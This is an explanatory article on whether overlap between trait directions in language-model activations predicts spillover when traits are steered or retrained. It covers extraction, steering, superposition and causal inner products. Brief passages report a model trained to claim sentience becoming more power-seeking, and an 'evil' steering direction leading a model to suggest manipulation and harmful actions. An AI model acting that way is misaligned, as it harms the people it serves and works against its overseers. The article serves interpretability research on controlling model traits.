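# Overlap between trait directions as a predictor of spillover when a language model's traits are edited

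## Trait directions, overlap and spillover

A trait direction is a vector in a large language model's internal activity that separates text showing a trait from text lacking it. The trait may belong to a personality (extraversion, carelessness), a persona (a villain, a strategic planner) or a set of values (confidentiality, honesty). Researchers use these directions to detect and change traits. An edit is any intervention meant to change a trait, whether it acts on the model while it runs or retrains the model's weights. Edits tend to change other traits too, which is called spillover. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, found that a model trained to claim sentience often becomes more power-seeking.

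Many trait directions overlap, meaning that they point partly the same way. If the directions for warmth and flattery overlap, it seems natural to expect that pushing a model toward warmth will also make it flatter somewhat more. Until recently, few people had tested this. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, observe that earlier researchers typically pushed on one trait and checked whether it changed as intended, but not whether other traits changed too.

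### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. The length of the list depends on the model. The main experiments in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) use Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, which has 3,072 numbers per activation, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, which has 8,192.

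Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to the activation it receives rather than replacing it. This running sum is called the residual stream. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the representation that every layer reads from and writes to, and from which the model produces the next token. A change to the stream at one layer therefore reaches all later layers. Making such a change requires access to the model's internals, so most of this research uses open-weight models, which anyone can download.

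A list of 3,072 numbers is also a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a way of moving from one point to another. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) traces the idea that such directions can carry meaning to Word2vec, an early system for turning words into vectors. In Word2vec, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Later work on representation engineering applied the idea to the activations of large language models and to concepts such as honesty.

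According to the linear representation hypothesis, moving a model's activation along a roughly straight line makes the model more likely to express the corresponding concept. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) supports this for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Trait expression changed near-linearly with the strength of the push, up to the strongest push the paper's experiments identified. However, Lambert mentions research suggesting that beyond some strength, pushing further may weaken the effect.

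### Extracting a direction

The most common way to find a trait direction is contrastive extraction, which Runjin Chen and colleagues automated in *Persona Vectors* (2025). *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this method for ten traits, one for each end of each Big Five dimension. One example is "consistent", a liking for routine and proven methods.

1. A strong language model receives a description of the trait and writes five pairs of instructions. One instruction in a pair elicits the trait, here by telling the model to prioritise traditional and established methods. Its partner suppresses the trait by asking for innovative and novel approaches. The same language model also writes forty questions that give the trait a chance to show, such as how a teacher should design next year's curriculum, and a rubric for scoring answers from 0 to 100.
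2. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of instruction. The other half stays in reserve for testing.
3. The researchers record the residual-stream activations at a chosen layer and average them over the tokens of each answer.
4. They average these vectors within each group and subtract one average from the other.

In symbols, with ā⁺ for the average activation over trait-showing answers and ā⁻ for the average over trait-lacking ones, the trait direction is the difference in means:

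v = ā⁺ − ā⁻

The subtraction works because both groups answer the same questions. Whatever the answers share, such as topic or grammar, mostly cancels, leaving what the instructions changed, including any side effects. If the answers in one group are also longer or ruder, the vector will include length and rudeness too. Mittal and colleagues built directions for 21 workplace values by dropping one value at a time from a prompt, and they acknowledge that dropping a value may also change how the model follows the others.

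Some groups filter the answers before averaging them. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) paired each of 20 questions with 5 phrasings of the instruction, used a second model to score each answer for the trait and for coherence, and kept only answers that passed both thresholds. Without this filtering, answers in which the model did not follow its instruction would blur the average.

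Each direction is also specific to a layer of the model. Feng and colleagues compared five layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, by steering along each trait's direction with the same coefficient. The average trait score was 71.4 out of 100 at layer 20 and between 50.5 and 56.9 at the other four, so they worked at layer 20. There are other ways to obtain directions. For example, *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) uses regression on numerical trait scores.

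### Overlap and steering

The usual measure of overlap between two directions u and v is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator cancels the effect of the vectors' lengths. The result ranges from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for directions at right angles to 1 for identical ones, and a value of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees. The overlap between two traits, such as warmth and flattery, is the same in whichever order they are compared.

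Steering is the simplest edit. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the trait direction to the activation x at some layer, usually at every token the model generates:

x′ = x + αv

The coefficient α sets the strength of the edit, and a negative α suppresses the trait. In Lambert's example of a direction labelled "evil", the model's advice becomes slightly less ethical at 0.5, the model suggests manipulation and harmful actions at 1.5, and it writes extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5.

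These coefficients do not transfer from one direction to another, because the raw difference in means is longer for some traits than for others, and activations themselves differ in size between layers and models. Many researchers therefore scale the push to the activation. Kozlowski and Boutyline first shrink the direction to length one, written v̂, and then use

x′ = x + α‖x‖v̂

with α = 0.33, so that every push is a third as long as the activation it modifies. Moskvoretskii and colleagues do nearly the same with the average length of activations at the layer. Equal pushes matter for the study of spillover, since otherwise one trait might appear to disturb its neighbours more only because its vector happened to be long.

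Simple geometry gives a reason to expect overlap to matter. Suppose that A and B are trait directions of length one, with a cosine of 0.5. A step of length α along A also moves the activation by 0.5α in the direction of B. It is less certain that the model's behaviour changes accordingly, because the direction that best separates two kinds of text need not be the read-out direction, the one along which a small change in activations most changes what the model does.

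### The spillover matrix

A square table can show spillover between many traits. Each row is a trait that an edit targets, each column is a trait that researchers measure, and each cell holds the change in the measured trait after the edit. The diagonal contains the intended effects, and every other cell is spillover. Hunter and colleagues write the cell for target A and measured trait B as S(A → B), the score of B after eliciting A minus its score in the untouched model.

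The most common way to fill the cells is to have a second language model, the judge, score the edited model's answers against a rubric. Judge ratings agree fairly well with human ratings. When three human experts rated 200 answers from Feng and colleagues' study, their average rating correlated with the judge's at 0.91. Scoring methods differ between studies. Bhandari and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 5 and steer each trait both up and down. Each cell is the difference between the two scores, so it can range from −4 to 4. Hunter and colleagues score from 0 to 100, discard answers that give no evidence about the trait, and convert the rest to log-odds, which makes a move from 95 to 99 count far more than a move from 50 to 54. They then divide by the spread of scores for that trait to make the columns comparable.

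Questionnaires are an alternative, but a model's description of itself often differs from its behaviour. To avoid this problem, Feng and colleagues rewrote the items of a 44-item Big Five inventory as everyday situations and had a judge rate what the model would do in them.

Kozlowski and Boutyline used token probabilities instead of judges. They steered the model's representation of a word such as "piano" toward *beautiful*, asked the model whether the word was more *soft* or *hard*, and recorded the change in the probability of *soft*. This method is exact and takes little compute, but it measures word associations rather than behavior in a conversation.

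The table below shows an invented spillover matrix next to the matching cosines. The changes are in points on a judge's scale from 0 to 100.

| Edited trait | Cosine with warmth | Cosine with flattery | Cosine with carelessness | Change in warmth | Change in flattery | Change in carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.1 | +40 | +22 | +3 |
| Flattery | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | +9 | +45 | +12 |
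| Carelessness | −0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −15 | +6 | +60 |

The cosine between two trait directions is the same in either order, but spillover can differ depending on which trait is edited. Editing warmth raises flattery by 22 points, while editing flattery raises warmth by only 9. With three distinct cosines for six spillovers, a forecast based on the cosine alone predicts the same value for both edits in a pair, so it can't be exactly right for both when their spillovers differ.

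### The prediction problem

Suppose that somebody covers up the six off-diagonal changes in the table and leaves only the cosines. How well could one fill them in?

The easiest test to pass is whether the cosine and the change in the other trait have the same sign. They do in five of the six cells in the invented table, the exception being the small rise in carelessness after an edit to warmth. A harder test is whether larger cosines go with larger changes. The usual statistic for this is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 for a perfect match in order and 0 for no relation. In the invented table it is 0.84, but six cells are far too few for that number to mean much. Hunter and colleagues studied 24 traits, which gives 552 off-diagonal cells for each model, and they score every forecast of spillover by this correlation. They also leave out edits that failed to move their own target,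 since a failed edit provides no evidence about side effects.

Predicting the size of the spillover is the most demanding test of overlap. The simplest rule multiplies the intended effect in a row by the cosine, which assumes that movement along either direction changes behaviour at the same rate. The rule gives 0.5 × 40 = 20 points for the effect of warmth on flattery, close to the 22 in the table. It gives 22.5 for the effect of flattery on warmth, but the table has 9.

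For real pairs of traits, the cosine rule can be off by more. Feng and colleagues found a cosine of 0.601 between their directions for "nervous" and "careless". Steering toward nervousness at α = 2 raised the nervous score by 83.8 points. Multiplying that by the cosine predicts a rise of about 50 in carelessness, but the actual rise was 15.4. The careless score could have gone much higher, since steering along its own direction at α = 1 took it above 80. Feng and colleagues reasonably interpret the small side effect as a sign that steering stays on target despite the overlap. But the result also gives reason not to treat a cosine as the fraction of an effect that will spill over.

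A high starting score can hide spillover, because the judge's scale leaves little room for a rise. The same model scored 93.5 out of 100 for dependability before any steering, and steering along the "dependable" direction itself added only 0.2 points. An edit to an overlapping trait therefore could not raise the score noticeably, however large the cosine. Near-zero spillover in such a case is weak evidence against overlap as a predictor.

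The reason to forecast spillover is that measuring it directly takes more work. A full behavioural battery tests every edit on every trait, so it grows with the square of the number of traits. The work of extracting the directions grows only in proportion to the number of traits, and each cosine then takes a few thousand multiplications. Hunter and colleagues made 240 elicitation runs and wrote 3,683 test questions. Putting each question once to each edited model comes to about 880,000 answers, all of which need judging. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits, with 40 prompts per trait and five steering strengths besides the unsteered baseline. A complete matrix for those traits would have 2,756 off-diagonal cells at each strength.

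Developers can also compute cosines before an edit, when they can still choose different training data or a different target. If the cosines only rank off-target traits correctly by spillover, a developer could use them to decide which traits to test first. To skip the tests, the developer would need a forecast that also reliably predicts the size of the spillover and rarely misses a large spillover between traits whose directions barely overlap.

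## What superposition theory predicts about interference between traits

How well the cosine between two trait directions predicts spillover depends partly on why the directions overlap. They may overlap because the layer has too few dimensions to keep every feature separate. A feature is any property of the text, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. A layer with 4,096 numbers per activation has at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably needs to represent far more features than that. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all at right angles. This causes interference, which means that an active feature slightly changes the reading of every other feature whose direction overlaps with its own. Trait directions may also overlap because the traits themselves are related.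 The two explanations lead to different predictions about spillover.

### Storing five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied networks small enough to draw. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

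h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. To recover that feature, the network takes the dot product of h with the same Wᵢ and adds a constant bᵢ, called the bias. The ReLU function then turns any negative result into zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

When the network had two dimensions for five features, the number of features it stored depended on their sparsity. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

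The loss explains why. Without the ReLU, it behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as more features get a direction of length one. The second rises with the square of every overlap, and it rises fast enough that storing more features than dimensions never pays. The ReLU changes this. If only feature i is active, at full strength, the error it causes in feature j is

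Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

This is zero whenever the expression inside the brackets is negative, so a negative overlap causes no interference, and a slightly negative bias also cancels the effect of a small positive overlap. Interference stays low as long as few features are active at once. When many are active, their small contributions add up and exceed the bias, so overlap causes more interference for dense features than for sparse ones.

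### Features that occur together

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that always occur together and on features that never do. With two correlated pairs and two dimensions, the network put the members of each pair at right angles. With three correlated pairs, two dimensions were too few for that, so the network placed the members of each pair side by side, and the six directions formed a hexagon. Features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions.

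Under more pressure, correlated features merged. Instead of storing a and b separately, the network stored their combination (a + b)/√2 and dropped the difference between them. How many of the three pairs merged depended on how often the features were active:

| Share of inputs in which a feature is active (approximate) | Result for three correlated pairs |
|---|---|
| Up to 5% | No pair merges |
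| 5–15% | One pair merges |
| 15–20% | Two pairs merge |
| 25–50% | All three pairs merge |
| Over 50% | The network keeps only the directions in which the data vary most |

If two traits had merged like this, the cosine between their directions would be 1. Steering toward either trait would move both equally, and the layer would have no direction that represents one without the other.

In these experiments, overlap between correlated features is a last resort. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that it can also be useful. They trained the same kind of network on real text. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a Wikipedia corpus, excluding words like "the", and the input recorded which of them appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. The network's estimate for each word is that word's own signal plus a contribution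 from every other word present, weighted by the overlap between the two words. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so a positive overlap between them lets the presence of one count as evidence for the other.

"Beatles" is an extreme case. The network almost entirely failed to recover it when shown the word alone, but in real passages its estimates explained more than half of the variance because the surrounding words supplied the evidence. Interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles".

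Directions in these networks clustered by meaning when all 10,000 words had to fit in 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also common in language-model training. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier toy models to the data. In the older experiments, paired features occurred together but varied independently in strength, so merging them lost a lot of information. In real text, a fairly small number of broad patterns explains much of the co-occurrence between words, and overlapping directions can use those patterns with little loss of information.

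### How much overlap chance produces

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.016 for d = 4,096. Equivalently, the angle between them clusters around 90 degrees with a standard deviation of 1/√d radians, a result that *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) traces to the mathematician Émile Borel. In 4,096 dimensions, about 95% of random pairs are therefore within two degrees of a right angle. A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees.

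Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard bound on the probability of such an accident. For vectors whose entries are random signs, scaled to length one,

P(|cos| > μ) ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2)

With d = 4,096 and μ = 0.3, the right-hand side is about 2 × 10⁻⁸⁰. Comparing many directions does not rescue the accident. A million random directions form half a trillion pairs, and by the same bound the chance that even one pair has a cosine beyond 0.13 is below one in a thousand. (Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derive the limiting distributions of these extreme angles.)

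A trained network can arrange its features to overlap less than random ones would, but not much less. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, cite a lower bound on overlap. When there are many more vectors than dimensions d, at least one pair must have an overlap of about 1/√d or more. They also examined the output matrices of four families of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token as a feature. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, as the theory predicts.

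A network could give a few pairs of features more overlap than random directions would have. Opposite directions have a cosine of −1, and neighbours in a regular pentagon have one of 0.31. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, it stored the features in opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity. Having more features than dimensions can therefore create strong overlaps within small groups, but in the toy models these tend to be negative. A large set of traits with strong positive overlaps is harder to explain this way.

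A more serious problem with using 1/√d as the chance level is that activations do not fill their space evenly. In the middle layers of UniAR, a model that generates both text and images, two random text activations have an average cosine similarity of 0.75, according to *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026). Contrastive extraction removes whatever all activations share, but the remainder can still lie mostly along a few directions.

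*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives an idea of the size of this effect. For each of 500 concepts, the researchers took the activation of Gemma3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, on a prompt asking about the concept and subtracted the average activation for 100 unrelated words. The cosines between the resulting vectors had a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.281. For random directions in the model's 5,376 dimensions, the standard deviation would be 0.014, about a twentieth as large. We would expect a standard deviation of 0.281 from random directions in only 13 dimensions.

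A cosine of 0.3 between two traits therefore can't be explained by random packing, but it may still be unremarkable, because it would be about one standard deviation above the average among those 500 concepts. To show that two traits are especially close, researchers need to compare their cosine with cosines between unrelated concepts extracted from the same model in the same way.

### Overlap as a storage cost

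*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental from structural interference. In its example of incidental interference, a model reuses the same dimensions for marine biology and abstract algebra because the two rarely come up together. Interference is structural when the arrangement of features carries information, as when the days of the week share a subspace that preserves their order.

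If traits overlap only as a side effect of how the model stores them, the typical cosine between two trait directions is about 0.016, and a steering push of length α along one trait moves the activation by only 0.016α along another. Spillover should then be small and about as often negative as positive. It should also shrink in wider models, because the typical cosine falls from 0.018 with 3,072 dimensions to 0.011 with 8,192. The arrangement of trait directions would depend partly on the model's random initialization, so a spillover matrix measured in one model would be of little use for predicting spillover in another.

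Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, observe that research on steering has mostly treated side effects as a consequence of random superposition. But even in the toy models, features are not packed completely at random. Features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions, so some pattern could recur across models trained on similar text. For traits, this might mean that steering toward one makes traits that rarely occur with it slightly less likely.

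A steering push could also produce more interference than the model normally encounters. The biases in a toy network are just negative enough to filter out the interference that its training data cause, so interference from a steering push may get past them. Similarly, Elhage and colleagues found that when superposition formed, their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input designed to cause errors.

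### Overlap as generalisation

The idea that overlap is useful is much older than language models. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) considered a network that represents each item as a pattern of activity over the same set of units. They wrote that orthogonal patterns would prevent all interference but would also remove one of the most interesting properties of such networks, automatic generalisation. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A network generalises in the same way if its patterns for the two animals are similar, because changing the connections that act on one pattern also changes the effect of the other.

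A single output unit can show this. Let a and b be the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas, both of length one, and let the unit's output be the dot product of its weights w with the current pattern. A learning step that raises the output for chimpanzees adds ηa to the weights, where η is the size of the step. The output for chimpanzees rises by η and the output for gorillas by η(a · b), so the ratio of the second change to the first is the cosine of the angle between the patterns. The same cosine rule held in the warmth and flattery example, where the change came from steering instead of training. Hinton and colleagues call this effect "interference" when the items are unrelated and the generalisation is harmful.

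If traits overlap because their meanings are related, those meanings should predict the sign and size of spillover. Edits that increase warmth should also increase friendliness and reduce cruelty in any model trained on similar text, and the model's width should make little difference. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that overlaps between semantic axes track human ratings in both Llama and Qwen models, which fits this explanation better than it fits random packing. Orthogonalisation would also be riskier, because it would remove real information. Kozlowski and colleagues suspect that forcing related features apart distorts the concepts.

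The 1986 chapter also describes how training could limit spillover. Suppose each ape's pattern has one part common to all apes and another specific to its species. At first, the network links the fact that chimpanzees like onions to both parts. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, those corrections unlink the fact from the common part, so it applies only to chimpanzees. By analogy, training on many warm but frank answers could teach a model warmth without flattery, whereas steering along a fixed direction provides no such correction.

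### Why traits do not fit the toy model

The toy model was designed for features that most text lacks, such as the mention of a particular person. But nearly every answer is to some extent warm or cold, careful or careless, honest or evasive, so many personality and value traits are active at once.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng proved that a layer can store m features in on the order of k² log m dimensions if at most k features are active at a time and each must be readable with a dot product. They also proved that the requirement can't be much lower. Squaring the total number of features only doubles this requirement, while doubling the number active at once quadruples it. About k log(m/k) dimensions would be enough if the model could use any method to read the features, but a single layer mostly works with dot products.

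Interference between traits can be estimated in the same way. Suppose a model reads each trait along its own direction, and 20 other traits are active at the same strength as the one it is reading. With random cosines in 4,096 dimensions, the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 7% of the signal. If all 20 cosines were 0.3, the interference would be six times as large as the signal. Reading each trait along its own direction therefore cannot separate traits that are dense and strongly overlapping, and a model would have to merge some of them or read them along other directions.

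*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) contains a proof that, under certain conditions, the most economical description of a model's activations in terms of features is unique, in the sense that any alternative with as few features must sometimes use at least twice as many at once. The conditions include that few features are active at a time and that features occur in all combinations. Traits probably violate both, since many are active at once and hardly any answer is both fawning and brutally frank. Without a guarantee of uniqueness, "warm" and "flattering" may be no more basic than "pleasant" and whatever distinguishes warmth from flattery.

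Traits also come in degrees. Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that record whether something is present from features that record a value, and the second kind can produce geometric structure even when the network isn't short of space. They trained a small network to say in which direction one US city lies from another, using the 1,000 most populous cities. It developed directions for the two map coordinates, although no pair of cities was correlated in the data. The network was 98% accurate when intact and 93% accurate with only those directions kept. Removing them reduced accuracy to 22%. If traits are combinations of a few underlying quantities, such as how positive or how forceful an answer is, they will overlap for the same reason that north and north-east have a cosine of 0.71 on a map of any size.

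Crowding should, if anything, affect common traits less than rare features. In the toy models of Liu and colleagues, the most frequent features were closest to orthogonal, and rarer ones overlapped more. A large positive cosine, such as the one Feng and colleagues found between nervousness and carelessness, is therefore better evidence of related meanings, or of something else the two directions share, than of crowding. If so, the cosine should at least help predict the direction of spillover between traits.

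It need not predict the size. Features can have nearly parallel directions and still be readable without interference, as Garg and colleagues proved by constructing an example. They start with nearly orthogonal vectors cᵢ, one for each feature, and add the same vector to all of them:

aᵢ = cᵢ + λa*

Suppose feature i has the direction aᵢ = cᵢ + λa*, and the model reads it along a different vector, bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*, where a* and b* are nearly orthogonal to each other and to every cᵢ. With λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9. But the dot product of aᵢ with bⱼ is close to zero for different features, so steering along one barely changes the reading of another. This requires long vectors, with most of their length in the part they share. If all the vectors have a length of about one, the feature directions must be nearly orthogonal. Whether interference occurs depends on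 the angle between one feature's direction and another's read-out direction, which the cosine between two trait directions does not measure.

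## Why a cosine can differ from a causal effect

The read-out direction of a behaviour has a precise definition. Let f_B(x) be a score for behaviour B, such as the log-odds that an answer flatters the user, as a function of the activation x at the layer where steering takes place. The read-out direction g_B is the gradient of f_B at x, a vector whose entries give the rate at which the score changes with each number in the activation. For a small push α along a trait direction v_A of length one,

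f_B(x + αv_A) ≈ f_B(x) + α g_B · v_A

The spillover from A to B is therefore about α g_B · v_A. This formula does not include the other trait direction, v_B, so forecasting spillover from the cosine of v_A with v_B means using v_B as a substitute for g_B.

The same push changes trait A, its target, by about α g_A · v_A. The cosine rule, which multiplies this intended effect by the cosine, is exact within this approximation if g_A = kv_A and g_B = kv_B for the same positive number k. If each read-out direction points along its trait direction but the lengths differ, the cosine still gives the right sign. For equally strong edits, it also correctly ranks their effects on any one trait, but not their effects across different traits.

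Overlap does matter under such favourable conditions. *Superposition Without Interference* (2026) includes a simulation in which a model's representation is a sparse linear combination of features. When the features overlapped less, intervening on one of them left a smaller gap between the model's output and the correct output.

### Two worked cases

Suppose that

v_A = (1, 0, 0), v_B = (0, 1, 0), g_B = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

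The two trait directions are at right angles, so their overlap is 0. But g_B · v_A = 0.6, so steering two units along v_A raises B by 1.2.

Now keep v_A and suppose instead that

v_B = (0.6, 0.8, 0), g_B = (0, 1, 0)

The overlap is 0.6, but g_B · v_A = 0, and no amount of steering along v_A moves B.

Testing v_B on its own trait would not reveal the problem, because the cosine between v_B and g_B is 0.8 in both cases, so two units of steering along v_B raise B by 1.6 in both.

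More generally, let θ be the angle between v_A and v_B, and φ the angle between v_B and g_B. The angle between v_A and g_B can then be anything from the difference between θ and φ to their sum (if the sum is at most 180 degrees). The two cases are at opposite ends of this range, with angles of 90 − 37 = 53 degrees and 53 + 37 = 90 degrees. If the overlap is 0.3 and the read-out direction has length one and a cosine of 0.8 with v_B, the effect per unit of steering could be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.81.

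Most values in that range are very unlikely to arise by chance. If the part of g_B perpendicular to v_B pointed in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the effect would average 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, with a standard deviation of only 0.009, and the cosine would be an excellent predictor. But trait directions seem to occupy far fewer dimensions than the layer has. Thirteen dimensions would match the spread of cosines among 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B, and with that many the standard deviation would be about 0.17. The cosine can also be a bad predictor if the rest of g_B is systematically related to v_A.

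The way the directions were extracted could produce the case with an overlap of 0.6. Suppose A is wordiness and B is flattery. If the flattering answers used for extraction were also longer than the plain ones, the two directions would overlap, but making the model wordier need not make it more flattering. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives a similar example. If French text were disproportionately about men, a classifier trained to detect French from activations could learn to use maleness as evidence of French.

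### What later layers do to a direction

The zero-overlap case could arise in the layers after the steering. Suppose one of them adds 0.75 units along v_B for every unit it receives along v_A, and the final score for B rises by 0.8 for each unit along v_B. The read-out direction at the steered layer is then 0.8 × (0.75, 1, 0) = (0.6, 0.8, 0), as in the worked case. Steering along v_A therefore raises the score for B, even though v_A and v_B are at right angles at that layer.

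Steering can spill over from trait A to trait B but not from B to A. If g_A = (1, 0, 0), steering along v_B leaves A unchanged, while steering along v_A raises B by 0.6 per unit. The cosine is the same in both cases, so it can't capture this difference. Spillover measured after training is also asymmetric.

Later layers change directions a great deal. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares steering directions for the same property at different depths in four models with 28 to 34 layers. The absolute cosine between directions two layers apart was about 0.5, and at eight layers apart it was close to that of random directions. The only exception was a direction based on risk personas, which kept a cosine of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers.

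This finding alone does not invalidate cosines between traits. If later layers only rotated all directions together, the angles between them would stay the same, and the paper reports that the relations between directions survive the rotation. The cosine becomes misleading when layers stretch some directions more than others, or when the presence of one feature changes what the layers add along another feature's direction.

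Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that orthogonal directions can still affect each other when researchers intervene on them. They therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing the activation's component along either one does not change how strongly the model expresses the other, including through nonlinear effects across layers. Unlike computing a cosine, testing for this independence requires intervening on the running model. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) points out that steering one concept at a time shows that the model represents the concept and that researchers can manipulate it, but not that the concept is independent of others.

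### The causal inner product

A trait direction and a read-out direction are different kinds of object. A trait direction v_A is a displacement from one activation to another, while a read-out direction g_B turns an activation into a number. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains the difference through changes of coordinates. If we double the first coordinate of every activation and halve the weights that read it, the model's output stays the same. The displacement (0.6, 0.8, 0) becomes (1.2, 0.8, 0), and its cosine with (1, 0, 0) rises from 0.6 to 0.83. The product g_B · v_A does not change, because the first entry of g_B halves while that of v_A doubles.

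Yao and colleagues show that some changes inside attention, the mechanism by which tokens exchange information, can alter the cosines between a model's internal vectors without altering its output. The change they analyse doesn't affect the residual stream, where most trait directions are taken, so it doesn't cast doubt on the cosines between those directions. They also accept that the angles in a particular trained model are facts about that model. To generalise beyond that model, researchers would have to show that the angles are stable across training runs.

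Park and colleagues proposed a replacement for the ordinary cosine. They worked at the model's last step, where the read-out directions follow from its formula. The model turns the text so far into a vector λ, stores a vector γ(y) for each word y, and chooses the next word with probability proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore

λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The difference between the two word vectors is the read-out direction for this choice. If the model represents the change from male to female linearly, the differences for other pairs, such as "actor" and "actress", point in the same direction.

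Training does not determine the angles between these directions. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix, and every context vector λ by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, can change the angles but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Park and colleagues therefore use meaning to choose an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are causally separable, for example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product makes the directions for every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal.

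To find one, they assume that when a word is drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is statistically independent of its value on any causally separable concept. This leaves a family of possible inner products, from which they pick a simple one without having a principle that singles it out. For concepts W and Z with read-out directions g_W and g_Z, it is

⟨g_W, g_Z⟩ = g_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ g_Z

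where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. The same matrix gives the direction for steering W:

v_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ g_W

Steering along v_W changes the read-out of Z by g_Z · v_W per unit, which equals ⟨g_W, g_Z⟩. Overlap now equals the linear effect, but only because the method changes both the steering vector and the measure of overlap. The equality need not hold for a trait direction computed from a difference in means. The new measure is also symmetric, so it cannot represent a difference between spillover from W to Z and spillover from Z to W.

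Park and colleagues tested the idea on 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals and pairs of languages, in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. Every concept had a consistent direction except the relation between a thing and its parts. Most pairs of concepts had nearly orthogonal directions under the causal inner product, while related concepts formed clusters. Steering the model from male to female on contexts such as "Long live the" raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but barely changed the log-odds of the capitalized "King" over "king".

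The ordinary inner product worked better than expected on LLaMA-2. But it showed overlap between the direction from frequent to infrequent words and many unrelated concepts, and little overlap between the related directions from English to French and from French to German. On Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google, the causal inner product still reflected meaning, but the ordinary one did not.

Orthogonality after this correction is weaker evidence than it looks. Cov(γ)⁻¹ has the same effect as whitening, which rescales the space until the word vectors vary equally in every direction. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the orthogonality Park's group reported for hierarchies of concepts appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. According to Yao and colleagues, Golechha's group attributes this to both high dimension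 and whitening.

Applying the causal inner product to traits would require further assumptions. Park and colleagues do not address intermediate layers, where most steering takes place and activations do not act directly on a fixed list of word vectors. Personality traits also lack neat word pairs. A causal inner product guarantees right angles only between concepts that can vary independently of each other, which may not be true of warmth and friendliness.

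### Different vectors with the same effect

Measuring angles perfectly would not settle which vectors to compare, because different vectors can have the same effect on behaviour. If no behaviour depends on the third coordinate in the worked cases, steering along (1, 0, 0) changes the model's behaviour in the same way as steering along (1, 0, 1).

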